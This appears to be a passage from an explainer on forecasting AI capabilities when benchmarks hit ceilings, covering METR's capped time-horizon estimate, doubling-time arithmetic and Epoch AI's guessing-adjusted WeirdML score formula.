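METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, they would reach 160 hours about 13 months after a true value of 16 hours, 17 months after 8.5 hours, or six months after 55 hours. The uncertainty about this one capped measurement therefore moves the date by almost a year, and uncertainty about the doubling time would widen the range further.

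Below a ceiling, a correction can be more exact. For WeirdML, Epoch AI rescales each result by the score that guessing would earn and the highest score possible:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{guessing}}{\text{maximum} - \text{guessing}}$$

If guessing earns 10% and the maximum is 90%, the formula converts a raw score of 74% to 80%. But if two systems both score 90%, it converts both scores to 100%, so we can't use it to tell which system is better.

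A forecaster needs a measurement from above the ceiling to narrow the range. In the example, if a better grader measured a capability of 6 in year 6, the forecaster could rule out both the slowdown and the jump. A measurement of 4.5 that year would move the expected date from year 8 to year 20.
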